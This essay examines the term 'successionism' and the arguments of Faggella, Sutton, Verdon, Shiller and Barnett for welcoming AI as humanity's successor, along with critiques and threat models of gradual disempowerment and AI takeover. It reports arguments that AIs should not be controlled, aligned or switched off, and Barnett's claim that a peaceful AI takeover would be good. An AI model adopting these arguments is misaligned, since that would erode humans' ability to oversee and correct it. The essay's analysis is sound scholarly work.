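# "Successionism": the label and the case against welcoming humanity's replacement by AI

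## Where the word "successionism" comes from and how its users define it

Successionism is the acceptance or welcoming of artificial intelligence as humanity's replacement. The word has been used in debates about AI since at least October 2024, and most people who use it oppose the view. Those they call successionists, including a winner of computing's Turing Award, hold that machines may come to surpass humans in ability and perhaps in moral worth, and that people should then let the machines inherit the future. Opponents answer that this means consenting to human extinction on behalf of billions of people who have not been asked.

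Writers also disagree about what the word means. Some reserve it for people who expect everyone to die and do not mind. Others apply it to anyone open to machines directing the future, even if humans survive. An accusation that is fair under one definition can be absurd under another, so it helps to distinguish the definitions before considering the arguments.

### The concepts involved

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly every task. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sorts forecasts about it into camps. One camp, under the heading of the extinction doctrine, predicts that humanity will lose control of superintelligent systems, through a sudden takeover or by ceding one function after another, and that nobody could win control back afterwards. That is only a prediction. A successionist can agree with every word of it and differ in not minding,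 or in being glad. (The same paper has a "replacement doctrine", which is a false friend here. It concerns AI replacing workers at their tasks, in a world whose economics and geopolitics otherwise stay much as they are.)

Alignment means making an AI's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. In *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat gives the usual case for it, which is that AI increasingly makes decisions with serious consequences for society and should therefore make them ethically and in a way that earns trust. The definition of alignment doesn't specify which people, so an AI can be perfectly aligned with an owner who does not care whether the rest of humanity survives.

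Extinction is the death of every human being, whereas disempowerment is the loss of humans' ability to decide their future, which can happen even while people live long and comfortable lives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how it could happen without a coup or a conspiracy among machines. They argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed roughly in line with human interests because none of them could run without human participation. Voting and consumer choice are the visible controls, but the need for human workers also did much to keep institutions in line. Once machines do the jobs better, institutions can grow without looking after people. Companies that profit from the change then use their money to push policy and public opinion towards more of it, and anyone who holds out loses ground to those who do not. The result is an effectively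 irreversible loss of human influence, which Kulveit and colleagues count as an existential catastrophe in its own right.

A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake, as a dog's do on most views. Whether an AI could be one is an open question, and taking it seriously does not make anybody a successionist, because one can think that an AI's suffering would matter and still want humans to be around. Even *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit's essay against successionism, says it is unsound to flatly deny that AIs could be moral patients.

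### Critch's definition

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who works part-time for the University of California, Berkeley, used the word in an October 2024 post titled *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*. He wrote it for effective altruists, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good, to explain why he had gone into healthcare even though he expected AI to kill everyone.

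Critch's explanation is economic. He supposes that humanity survives the arrival of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the whole range of human mental work, and that engineers have even made it obedient. Industry then automates. Critch separates a machine economy (mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing, freight and everything else machines need to build and maintain more machines) from a human economy of healthcare, farming, education and entertainment, which serves people but not machines. Once the machine economy can sustain itself, it no longer needs people as workers or customers. It thrives while the human economy declines, until pollution, exhausted resources or war drives humanity extinct. Critch gives this route to extinction a 50 per cent chance.

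Critch thinks a small but increasingly powerful fraction of people would allow AI to replace humanity because they would be fine with it, up to the point where they die too. "For lack of a better term", he calls their attitude successionism, "the acceptance of machines as a successor species replacing humanity". To count as a successionist in his sense, someone must go beyond believing that AI will amount to one or more new species, "foreseeing that those species will lead to human extinction during our lifetimes" and accepting it.

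This definition is strict about what a person must believe. It excludes a technologist who expects AI to make everyone healthy and rich, even if that expectation proves catastrophically wrong. It also excludes a philosopher who would be content for machines to inherit the Earth in ten thousand years, and someone who wants an AI to govern a living human population. But it requires no particular motive, so a person who accepts humanity's replacement for bad reasons, or for hardly any reason, still counts as a successionist.

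Critch lists six attitudes that can lead to successionism. He begins with egoism or tribalism. A person who will die someday anyway may care more about his own goals, or his group's, than about what his machines do to everyone else. Critch compares such people to tobacco companies and to arms dealers who stoke conflicts for money. Shortsightedness is a related attitude, in which someone fixes on a near-term goal and gives no weight to whether humanity outlasts it, much as some oil executives do nothing about global warming. Misanthropes actively want humanity destroyed. People angry about the damage humans have done to the environment, other species or past cultures may want humanity punished, but Critch replies that annihilation is far too great a punishment.

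Critch calls the other three attitudes "sacrificial". Sacrificial transhumanism is a willingness to give up humanity in exchange for a transhumanist future, one in which technology has remade what a person is. Critch doesn't object to people altering themselves, but he does object to their sacrificing everyone else for it, which he calls "unnecessarily disloyal to humanity". Sacrificial romanticism with AI starts from romantic relationships with chatbots, which he counts among the fastest-growing uses of the technology. Such a relationship can make it seem beautiful to die, or for all humans to die, in favour of an artificial loved one. In sacrificial "AI parentism", people regard AI systems as humanity's children and conclude that humanity should make way for them, as parents always have for their children. Critch replies that nobody needs to sacrifice humanity to develop AI.

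Half of the attitudes on this list don't involve wanting a successor. An egoist wants profits and would take them from any machine, whether or not it had a mind. A shortsighted executive has no view about what replaces humanity. A misanthrope wants humans gone and presumably doesn't care what causes it. Only the sacrificial attitudes involve wanting something to follow humanity's loss, and even then a romantic may want one particular AI more than a new species.

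Shortsightedness also fits badly with the definition it is supposed to illustrate, because a successionist has to foresee human extinction and a person who never looks past next year does not. Critch may mean people who could foresee extinction but choose not to look, as the oil executives seem to do. That reading makes "foreseeing" a much weaker requirement than it sounded.

The evidence for the list is uneven too. Critch says he has met people who hold the transhumanist and parental versions, and believes he has seen instances of the romantic one. His only evidence for egoism and shortsightedness is analogies with other industries. His guess that between 1 and 10 per cent of AI developers would accept extinction comes from his own conversations.

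Still, the broad definition suits Critch's purpose, because he is worried about an outcome that does not depend on why people go along with it. He expects people with these different motives to form temporary alliances and give one another cover, without having to say which kind of successionist they are. He also thinks that making AI obedient would not solve this problem, because the people giving orders to a perfectly obedient AI may be indifferent to whether humanity survives.

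### The idea before the word

Others had published this view long before Critch named it. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a 1989 article in which the roboticist Hans Moravec, by his own description, "cheerfully concludes" that humanity will not outlast the next hundred years or so, and offers ideas for speeding up the change. He calls the machines that will take over "the children of our minds". Moravec fits Critch's definition better than most of the people critics now call successionists, because he both predicted humanity's end and welcomed it.

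Histories of the idea usually include two later episodes, both of which Sigal Samuel recounts in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In 2015, Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", meaning that Musk gave digital minds less weight merely because they were not human. In 2022, the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), which advocates developing advanced AI as fast as possible and, in Verdon's words, "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

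The noun "succession" was also already in use. Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward), gave a talk on AI succession in 2023. In a public discussion that year with Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto, he argued, by Rifat's account, that it may one day be desirable and even necessary to grant autonomy to advanced AI agents. The last part of his September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was titled "Succession to AI". In an abstract for a 2026 lecture, *The future of AI*, Sutton suggests that people can view AI as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", and that if so they should embrace it with courage and pride.

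That abstract does not mention anyone dying. Sutton comes closest to the subject in an exchange with the writer David A. Price, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* reproduces in part. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity, and Sutton began his answer by saying he did not think there was "anything sacred about human DNA". That sounds like acceptance of a hypothetical, but Sutton was not forecasting that anyone now alive will see it happen, so even this answer does not quite fit Critch's definition.

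Sutton's audience would have understood "succession" as an event or a stage in the history of intelligence. Critch used "successionism" for the state of mind of people who let that event happen, and he included the death of humanity in its meaning. He also applied the word to people who have no theory of cosmic history and would be surprised to hear that they belonged to a school of thought. Later critics credit him with naming the idea, but he doesn't claim to have invented the word, and his phrase "for lack of a better term" suggests he meant it as a stopgap.

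### How the meaning widened

The people who took up the word mostly left Critch's economics behind. Nina Panickssery's *why i am not a successionist* (2025) is aimed at a philosophical argument. Utilitarianism, the doctrine that we should bring about as much well-being or value as possible, seems to imply that if we built an AI that really did maximise value, we should be OK with its replacing us. She notes that sensible people add caveats, about how hard it would be to define value correctly or to check that the AI was pursuing it. (Her own objection appeals to a preference for her own kind, and she grants that a definition of value with biological humans written into it would be hard to justify.)

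A successionist in this sense has a moral theory, which Critch's arms dealer did not need. This sense also no longer includes a forecast. The claim is conditional on our building such an AI, so a person can accept it while thinking that nobody will build one for centuries, or ever.

Kulveit's October 2025 essay applies the word to ideologies rather than people. It defines successionist ideologies as memeplexes (sets of ideas that spread together) that present humanity's replacement by AI as "some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable". His list of their ingredients partly overlaps with Critch's. Guilt over humanity's treatment of nature corresponds to misanthropy, and the image of AIs as our children corresponds to AI parentism. Egoism and shortsightedness are missing because they are not ideas anyone spreads. Kulveit instead includes the charge of speciesism, appeals to the arc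 of history and the glorification of power.

Some of this raw material comes from people who say nearly the opposite. For example, Kulveit quotes a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen insists that humans will always be the masters of technology. Kulveit lists the passage as an ingredient and does not call Andreessen a successionist, but a hasty reader could easily get that impression.

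Kulveit also observes that defenders of succession tend to switch between a modest claim, that some form of succession may happen someday and may even be desirable, and an ambitious one, that the forms likely to happen if nobody prevents them are good. He disputes the ambitious claim but has some sympathy with the modest one, and allows that a much wiser humanity might one day choose to hand over to something else after long reflection. Under Critch's definition, the modest claim is not successionism, because it involves neither extinction nor a change within anyone's lifetime. Kulveit treats it as the position successionists retreat to under pressure, which makes it easy to suspect everyone who holds it of being a successionist.

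A competing label, "cheerful apocalyptics", also appeared in October 2025. Price used it for Sutton and like-minded technologists in a *Wall Street Journal* article about his exchange with Sutton. Frank Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, summarised them for the technology site Futurism as people who are fairly relaxed about humanity being "subjugated, replaced, or wiped out". A person could be relaxed about one of these three fates and appalled by the others.

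Samuel's May 2026 article in Vox brought the word to a general audience. She defines AI successionists as people who think AI is "our rightful heir — the next step in cosmic evolution". They believe AIs could become our moral superiors, so they think it is wrong to keep them down or even to align them with human values. They want humanity to usher in its successor and hand over the world, even "if that means we go extinct."

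The definition changed in three ways between Critch and Samuel, and Critch's tobacco company would fail Samuel's test on all of them. Critch's successionist foresees human extinction, whereas Samuel's only has to be willing to accept it if it came to that, and may think it probably never will. Samuel's successionists also want AIs to be humanity's heirs, so toleration of the kind Critch described would hardly count. The relation to alignment has reversed, since Critch worried about AIs that faithfully obey successionist owners, while Samuel's successionists object to making AIs conform to human values in the first place.

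Samuel uses the word more loosely in her reporting than in her definition. She describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025, organised by the AI market researcher Daniel Faggella. He argues for building a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that humanity should want it to inherit the future. Over drinks afterwards, one biologist looked forward to merging humans with AI, though he thought only a select group would make it through the change. An employee of a major AI company told her it would be fine if no humans survived, because the machines had been trained on human writing and so the human spirit would live on. Samuel treats the whole gathering as part of a successionist subculture, while acknowledging that some of those present were transhumanists who hope to keep a version of humanity going.

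The evidence is even weaker for the famous people she says have "come on board". Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, teased Verdon that "you cannot outaccelerate me". This shows that the three are friendly towards a movement that wants AI quickly, but not that any of them wants AI to replace humanity.

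An academic use followed within weeks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites Samuel's article and includes "AI successionists" in a discussion of how humanity might lose the power to set its own goals. The paper acknowledges that some of them, such as Faggella, explicitly oppose human torment and destruction, but includes them because their position "remains open to having humanity as we know it be replaced". This criterion is broader than accepting replacement, and it can include changes to humanity in which nobody dies.

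By this point the word covered two largely unrelated claims, which have had separate names since mid-2026. Control successionism is the view that human judgement should not steer the future. Its mild form is a proposal about institutions. It holds that AIs might be incorruptible in a way that officials are not, and that a machine process for combining everyone's preferences might govern better than a president. The strong form holds that humans should give up choosing and valuing altogether, including over their own lives, and leave both to AIs that act on their own volition. Experiential successionism concerns whose experiences make the world matter. It holds that a universe with AIs and no living humans could be as good as ours, or better.

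A person can hold either view without the other. Someone who wants a wise machine to govern eight billion contented people is a control successionist, but may be horrified by a world without humans. A philosopher might grant that a civilisation of happy machines would be good, yet insist that humans keep control of every decision about whether to create one. Experiential successionism is a judgement about the worth of a possible world, and further premises are needed to conclude that anyone should create that world, let alone sacrifice this one for it.

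Critics have since begun to give the first of those two people a separate label. Ruxandra Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes an employee of a large AI lab who expects permanent rule by a benevolent AI and prefers it to everyone dying, which he fears most. Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, an attack on the head of the AI company Anthropic, defines handoverism as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI with the final say over our species' future. People who hold this belief fall under the definition of control successionism but not under Critch's definition, because they want humans to live.

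In October 2026 the philosopher Émile Torres reported in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the older term, "successionism", was circulating, and pointed to Samuel and to a recent article by the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström. Torres objects that the term hides other views on which our species should disappear. Torres also defines it more narrowly, so that an AI successionist wants people to build autonomous superintelligences from scratch, which then displace us like an invasive species on an island. This definition excludes humans who upload their minds into computers, because those successors would be transformed versions of us. By that standard Samuel's biologist is not a successionist, and Torres thinks Altman isn't one either.

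### The definitions side by side

| Whose definition | Must humans die? | Welcomed or only tolerated? | Timescale | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, 2024 | Yes | Toleration is enough | Within our lifetimes | A small, powerful minority, through what it builds and buys |
| Panickssery, 2025 | AI replaces us | Being "ok with" it is enough | None | Not stated |
| Kulveit, 2025 | AI replaces humanity | Desirable, heroic or inevitable | None | Successionists tend to avoid the question, he complains |
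| Samuel in Vox, 2026 | No, but extinction is an acceptable price | Welcomed | None | "We", meaning humanity |
| *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, 2026 | No | Openness is enough | The future, undated | Humans, who may give up setting goals |
| Control successionism | No | Favoured | None | AIs, once in charge |
| Experiential successionism | The world it judges has no living humans | Judged as good as ours or better | None | Not part of the view |
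| Torres, 2026 | AI displaces our species | Favoured | None | Not stated |

In the timescale column, only Critch sets a limit, and removing it widens the word more than any other change. Almost nobody who thinks about it expects human beings to be here unaltered in a million years. Samuel, who finds the successionists alarming, agrees with them on this. Without a date, "accepting that something will succeed us" describes both Moravec, who wanted to speed up the process, and anyone who accepts that humans will evolve.

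The last column is nearly as awkward, because the definitions differ on who makes the choice. In Critch's account, a minority chooses for everyone, without a vote and largely without announcing it. In Samuel's, "we" hand over the world, which suggests that humanity decides together. These are very different things to object to. A critic who has the minority in mind is objecting to the legitimacy of the choice, and that objection would hold even if the successor were everything its admirers hope for.

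Samuel writes that "not everyone" at the symposium identified with this "relatively new term", which implies that some did. But she had agreed to name only the keynote speakers, and she doesn't report any of them using the label for themselves. Panickssery uses it to say what she is not. The people most often called successionists use their own terms. Verdon uses "e/acc", Faggella talks about a "worthy successor", and Sutton speaks of "succession" without the "-ism".

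## The case for welcoming an artificial successor

Of those whom critics call successionists, Daniel Faggella has written the most about what a successor should be like. In *Introducing ‘The Trajectory’*, which launched his podcast and newsletter, he complains that people argue about AI almost entirely as a matter of near-term policy, such as whether to speed up development or how to make the systems safe. He thinks these disagreements are minor compared with the question "To what end are we developing AI?"

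He answers that the end should be a worthy successor. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him describing it as "an entity with more capability, intelligence" and ability to survive than all of humanity. He lists moral value last, as something that follows from the other traits. His essay "A Worthy Successor" also requires that you would gladly have this entity, rather than humanity, "determine the future path of life itself".

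An AI that merely overpowered us would fail that test, and Faggella would agree that it was horrible, so describing such a machine does not refute him. It is harder to say whether anything could pass the test and whether we could tell that it had.

### Potentia and the flame

Faggella's word for what makes a being valuable is "potentia", which he takes from the seventeenth-century philosopher Baruch Spinoza. Spinoza held that each thing strives to go on existing, and that its potentia is its power to do so. Faggella uses the word for the whole range of powers that living things have acquired along the way. A shell is one, and so are eyesight, memory, language and love. Single cells had very few of these powers and humans have a great many, but he sees no reason why the range should stop widening at us. (Not everyone finds this clear. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is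 your successor*, writes as a former believer in succession, and his best guess is that potentia means "the spark of life".)

The metaphor of the flame and the torch applies this idea to humanity. Life is the flame, and each species is a torch that carries it for a while. Torches burn out, so someone who cares about the flame should want to pass it on, and should not mistake his own species for the thing worth protecting.

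The alternative is for humans to stay in charge forever, which Faggella calls an "eternal hominid kingdom" and considers a fantasy. Species change or die out, and humans are already looking for ways to change themselves. In *AGI as "Another Kind of Cell" in the Tissue of Life*, he expects both artificial general intelligence and the merger of people with machines to carry life beyond humanity. If he is right, even a ban on artificial successors would not keep people like us in charge.

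Faggella also thinks permanent human rule would be bad even if we could have it. If sea snails had been able to halt evolution at sea snails, there would have been no music or physics, and the snails could not have known what they were preventing. Faggella thinks we are in the same position with respect to whatever comes next. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, in a remark Landymore quotes, that "opposable thumbs" will not remain the seat of all moral value until the heat death of the universe.

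That seems right, but snails still exist. Evolution often adds new creatures without removing the old ones, so the comparison supports letting new kinds of mind come into being. It gives much weaker support to putting them in charge, and almost none to doing without humans. We also can't work out when to hand over from the fact that no species lasts forever, because a species might still have a very long time left.

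### Faggella's conditions

Faggella sets conditions on what may take over. Kylie Robison covered a gathering he hosted in San Francisco in June 2025 for *Wired*, in *Inside the AI Party at the End of the World*, and heard him say that a successor must be conscious and have "autopoiesis". Biologists use the term for a system that continually makes itself, but Faggella stretches it to mean that the successor keeps evolving and generating new kinds of experience. In *AI After Us*, Wright (2026) also asked him about two traits of a worthy successor, whether sentience matters, and which kinds of succession people should try to avoid.

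An unconscious machine would fail the first condition however efficiently it spread through the galaxy, because in Faggella's view the flame would have gone out. A conscious machine that reached a state of bliss and stayed there would fail the second.

Faggella also warns, according to Robison, that the current race to build artificial general intelligence is reckless and that humanity may not be ready for what it is building. His podcast has a series on governing the technology as well as one on worthy successors, and Faggella's *The Trajectory* lists a podcast interview with Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology on why the technology requires global coordination. This sets him apart from people who want the fastest possible development and trust that the result will be good.

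There is no agreed test for machine consciousness, so anyone who applies Faggella's first condition strictly should oppose a handover now, and perhaps for a very long time. But neither trait protects people, since a conscious and endlessly inventive AI might still have no use for us. Faggella's opposition to destroying humans is a separate commitment that does not follow from potentia.

### Succession as the next stage

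Richard Sutton reaches a similar conclusion without a theory of what makes a successor worthy. He starts from parenthood, asking in an interview that Landymore quotes whether you would want a button to turn your child off if it did the wrong thing. He thinks most discussion of AI assumes that we should want to control it. In a post that the Slashdot extract paraphrases, he asked why AI shouldn't become more powerful than people if it becomes smarter than them.

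Sutton bases this view on a history of the universe that he gave Dwarkesh Patel in their 2025 interview. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Life so far has consisted of replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. For example, two people can make a child without knowing anything about brains. Now humans are designing beings that they partly understand and can therefore change on purpose. Sutton considers this one of the universe's great transitions.

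The physicist Max Tegmark has a similar scheme, which Shapiro restates sympathetically. Insects and trees are Life 1.0, with bodies and behaviour largely fixed by their genes. Humans are Life 2.0, since we can learn and pass on what we learn. Life 3.0 can redesign its hardware too. Shapiro calls this model "entirely unassailable" at the material level. We have built machines that see further and push harder than we do, and no law of physics prevents machines from thinking or maintaining one another. He still rejects replacement, because the fact that machines could replace us does not show that they should.

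Sutton argues that AI should succeed humanity, not only that it could, based on a claim about what matters in humanity. *Can Humanity Survive AI* quotes him as saying, "Biological extinction, that's not the point." He says the light of humanity, by which he means our understanding, our intelligence and "our consciousness, if you will", can go on "without meat humans". In a 2015 talk, he had already asked his audience to suppose that everything fails and AI kills us all, and then asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called this sort of ambition "playing dice".

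Consciousness matters more here than Sutton's aside suggests. He can say that something like us continues if the machines are conscious, but if they are only intelligent, the universe may contain a lot of problem-solving with nobody for whom things go well or badly. Unlike Faggella, Sutton doesn't make consciousness a condition. His most careful statement has a different condition. He told the *Journal* that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he thinks their going would be OK.

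Elon Musk used a computing metaphor for the idea in October 2026, when he wrote in a post that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (reproduced in Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main program and then has nothing left to do. Many readers took him to be endorsing humanity's replacement, though he did not say in the post what should happen to humans.

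Guillaume Verdon's effective accelerationism appeals to physics. When a system exchanges heat with its surroundings, a sequence of events is e^(Q/kT) times as likely as the same sequence running backwards, where Q is the heat released, T the temperature of the surroundings and k Boltzmann's constant, so changes that release a lot of heat are hard to undo. The biophysicist Jeremy England built on this relation to suggest that matter with a steady supply of energy will tend, under some conditions, to organise itself into structures that are good at absorbing and dissipating it. Verdon and his co-author extended the idea to civilisations in their 2022 notes on the movement's principles. They think the universe favours civilisations that capture more free energy, and that people should help this along.

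The equation doesn't depend on whether the structure is made of carbon or silicon, hence the lack of allegiance to "the biological substrate". Someone could be indifferent to the material and still want every living person to flourish. Welcoming replacement requires the further claim that more capable minds are better to have around. The same notes also dismiss the worry about unconscious superintelligence, on the ground that "zombie" minds would lose out to conscious ones. That is a large empirical assumption. If it is wrong, Verdon's movement could be hurrying towards a future that Faggella would regard as a catastrophe.

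Ginevra Lily Davis, who wrote the essay "The Silicon Man", approaches the question of an artificial successor through alignment. According to Robison, she argued at Faggella's San Francisco gathering that it may be impossible to translate human values to machines and shortsighted to hard-code them. She proposed "cosmic alignment", which means building AI that seeks out deeper and more universal values that humans have not discovered yet.

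The proposal appeals to anyone who thinks that earlier generations got morality badly wrong, since we would not want a machine to lock in the values of 1750. But it works only if there are universal values for the machine to find and the machine cares about them once it finds them. We would also have no way to check the answer. If an AI reported that the universal values required our disappearance, we would have to judge that claim by human values, which are too limited according to the proposal.

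### Shiller's argument from better lives

The philosopher Derek Shiller gave the view its most rigorous defence in "In Defense of Artificial Replacement", a 2017 article in the journal *Bioethics*. His argument does not rely on cosmic history or physics. With its assumptions spelled out, it runs as follows.

1. If we can give future generations a significantly better world at a comparatively small cost to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it.
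2. We will plausibly become able to create artificial creatures with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose.
3. We could therefore create creatures whose lives go significantly better than human lives.
4. The planet's resources are limited, and whatever sustains humans is not available to these creatures.
5. A future inhabited by such creatures in place of humans counts as a better world for future generations in the sense that premise 1 requires. (This premise carries the weight.)
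6. Humanity could bring itself to an end at a comparatively small cost to the people now alive.
7. So we have a strong moral reason to engineer our own extinction and give the planet's resources to the artificial creatures.

Most people accept the first premise because they picture something like cleaner air for their great-grandchildren. In Shiller's case, the humans who would have lived are never born, and other beings exist instead. Under the fifth premise this is an improvement, because all that matters is how well future lives go, regardless of whose they are.

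The philosopher Derek Parfit pointed out that any large policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two the people alive are almost entirely different from those who would have existed without it. When we say that conserving resources makes the future better, we are therefore usually comparing the lives of different people. Shiller extends this ordinary comparison to different kinds of being. Critics can reply that an act is only better if it is better for somebody, and that replacement benefits nobody. They can also argue that the continuation of humanity matters apart from how well each life goes.

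Because of the fourth premise, the argument supports human extinction and not just the creation of happy machines. Suppose that each unit of resources produces *a* units of well-being when it goes to artificial creatures and a smaller amount, *h*, when it goes to humans. Giving everything to the machines then produces the largest total. If humans keep a fraction *f* of the resources, the total falls by *f*(*a* − *h*) per unit of resources. If they kept 1 per cent, it would fall by less than 1 per cent, provided that human lives are worth living. Nearly all of the improvement is therefore possible without human extinction. To justify taking the last 1 per cent, Shiller would have to show that this small gain outweighs the loss of humanity, which is much harder than defending his first premise.

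The sixth premise restricts how extinction could happen. Killing people seriously harms them, so extinction would have to come through people no longer having children, and even that would be a heavy loss to those who want a family. It is hard to see how everyone could be persuaded to agree to it.

Even so, Shiller's argument avoids an objection that Shapiro makes to Faggella. Shapiro says that the case for replacement requires humanity to be inferior, unworthy and irredeemable, and that it seems to be rooted in misanthropy. He adds that even if a machine is superior, it doesn't follow that it should take over the cosmos. Shiller can think that human lives are good and deserve respect, so long as other lives could be much better. He also tries, in his first and fourth premises, to supply the step from "better" to "should replace" that Shapiro finds missing.

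### AI as insurance

A more modest argument is that if humanity is likely to destroy itself anyway, through nuclear war or an engineered disease, an AI that outlived us would at least preserve some intelligence. People who find the other arguments in this section repellent may still find this one appealing.

*Passing The Torch* (2025), a blog essay, applies a similar thought to scholarship. Pure mathematics, cosmology, philosophy and archaeology depend on surplus wealth, curiosity and institutions willing to pay for them, and for most of history people have not had all three for long. An artificial general intelligence could store copies of our knowledge in many places and take these subjects further than any human could, with unlimited patience and without having to please a government or a market. The essay concludes that if the survival of these disciplines matters most, AI dominance may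 be preferable to human continuity, though it acknowledges that humans would lose their central place.

That condition is doubtful, and the conclusion is much stronger than an insurance argument can support. Insurance pays out after a loss, so a backup that took over only after humanity had perished from some other cause would provide all the insurance needed, without having to dominate anybody beforehand.

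The case for building an AI to preserve something of value after human extinction depends on whether building it makes extinction more likely. Let *p* be the chance that humanity dies out if nobody builds such an AI, and *q* the chance if somebody does. Let the value of a surviving humanity be 1, and let *v* be the value of what the AI would preserve after our extinction, allowing for the chance that it fails too. The expected value is 1 − *p* without the AI and (1 − *q*) + *qv* with it, so the AI is worth building only if *qv* is greater than *q* − *p*.

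If building the AI adds no danger, *q* equals *p* and any positive *v* is enough, which is why the argument sounds so reasonable. But suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 20 per cent chance of dying out without the AI and a 40 per cent chance with it. Then *v* must be more than a half, which means the machine's future must be worth over half as much as ours, even after allowing for the possibility that the machine breaks down or isn't conscious. A person who is unsure about machine consciousness could easily put *v* lower than that.

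The argument also depends on the AI surviving the disaster that kills us. At present machines need people to build, power and repair them, so a war that destroyed humanity would probably destroy the AI as well. An AI that could survive without us would have to control mines, factories and power stations, and giving it that control might raise *q*. There may also be cheaper safeguards. Sealed archives would preserve much of what we know, and shelters might save some of us.

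### The objection from maximised proxies

Most of these arguments depend on a standard for judging one future better than another, and technologists often suggest something that sounds measurable, such as complexity. Critics reply that maximizing any such measure would produce an absurd future.

One measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints a given string of symbols. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than *n* − *c* digits. So at most one string in 2ᶜ has a description more than *c* digits shorter than itself, and almost every sequence of coin tosses is about as complex as a sequence of its length can be. A novel is much less complex than random letters of the same length, because its grammar and repeated words make it compressible. Maximizing complexity by this measure would therefore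 mean filling the universe with random noise.

Entropy is no better. For a system that could be in any of several states with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, which is highest when all the states are equally likely, as in a dispersed gas. Negentropy is the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy, so it is highest when the system is certain to be in a single state, as a perfect crystal is at absolute zero. Living things are neither random nor frozen, and although all three measures describe something about them, none measures what we value in them.

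Critics think "potentia" hides this problem. It seems safe only because nobody has a formula for it and so nobody can work out what maximising it would look like. The same is true of "intelligence". Spinoza's original sense of potentia suggests what the problem might look like. If potentia were simply the power to go on existing, a mindless, indestructible machine that copied itself forever might have more of it than any civilisation. Faggella can exclude that machine because he also requires consciousness, but the theory then depends on that requirement to avoid the problem.

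In a related parable, a visitor says he can use plastic plants and drones to give you more of whatever you like about a forest, such as the greenness or the birdsong. You can't list everything you like about a real forest, and you suspect that whatever you left off the list would disappear.

Some defenders think the parable is unfair because a plastic forest is so plainly worse. They ask us to imagine a better artificial forest, with trees the size of redwoods and plenty of wolves and bears that never attack anyone. American forests have been logged for centuries and have lost nearly all their great chestnuts, so it would be strange to treat their present state as ideal. One of these defenders adds that he would not want such a forest to replace all the others, because variety has value too. This is a sensible view of forests, and the same reasoning applied to minds supports having AIs as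 well as people.

Other defenders deny that Faggella's worthy-successor project involves maximising anything. They read it as an inquiry into which processes should shape the future, including how far power should be decentralised and how open a civilisation should be to changing its mind. On this reading, the assumption that humans must always be in charge is open to question, but the project does not presuppose that AIs will take their place. Potentia is then closer to a commitment to open-ended growth that respects individual people than to a quantity to be maximised.

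Faggella's choice of guests gives this some support. Emmett Shear, briefly the chief executive of OpenAI, imagines artificial general intelligence as a new kind of cell joining the tissue of life, and a cell can join a tissue without replacing the others. Another guest, the anthropologist Terrence Deacon, calls AI a "deep fake of intelligence", a view that someone campaigning for AI to succeed humanity would be unlikely to promote.

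But the reply fits the defenders' version better than it fits Faggella's. Faggella describes the series as exploring which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity". The defenders are right that he does not presuppose a world without people, but he does presuppose that something other than humanity will direct the future.

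## The case for humans and AIs living under shared rights

Matthew Barnett also expects AIs to end up running most of the world, and he thinks this could be good. Unlike Faggella and Sutton, he doesn't argue from the history of life or the universe, and he wants the people now alive to go on living, and preferably to live in comfort. He worked at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, before co-founding Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. He proposes that the law let AIs own property, make contracts and bring lawsuits, so that they can pursue their own goals peacefully alongside humans.

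### Barnett's answer to the charge

Mechanize published an essay in 2025 arguing that full automation is inevitable. One critic replied online that at least one of its authors had a philosophy in which succession by arbitrary AI agents was good and the demise of humans was no big deal. The critic also quoted a comment from two years earlier, in which Barnett described how he thought AI was most likely to go wrong and said this would be very bad. In that scenario, AI and robots go from producing a tenth of economic output to nearly all of it within one to ten years. Humans retire and keep their titles while AIs govern. The AIs' values then drift until the AIs stop listening to humans, who end up disempowered or extinct.

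Barnett answered that he still largely believed in the scenario but had used the word "disempowerment" carelessly. He thinks it would be wrong for AIs to seize power by force, but probably good, or at least neutral, for humans to willingly transfer it through law and trade. "A peaceful AI takeover would be good," he wrote. Another reader asked about AIs that lawfully bought up farmland until people could no longer feed themselves. Barnett said mass destitution and death would be bad whoever caused them, but he expects automation to create so much wealth that people could easily live on dividends, welfare payments, family support or jobs like childcare, where customers may prefer a human.

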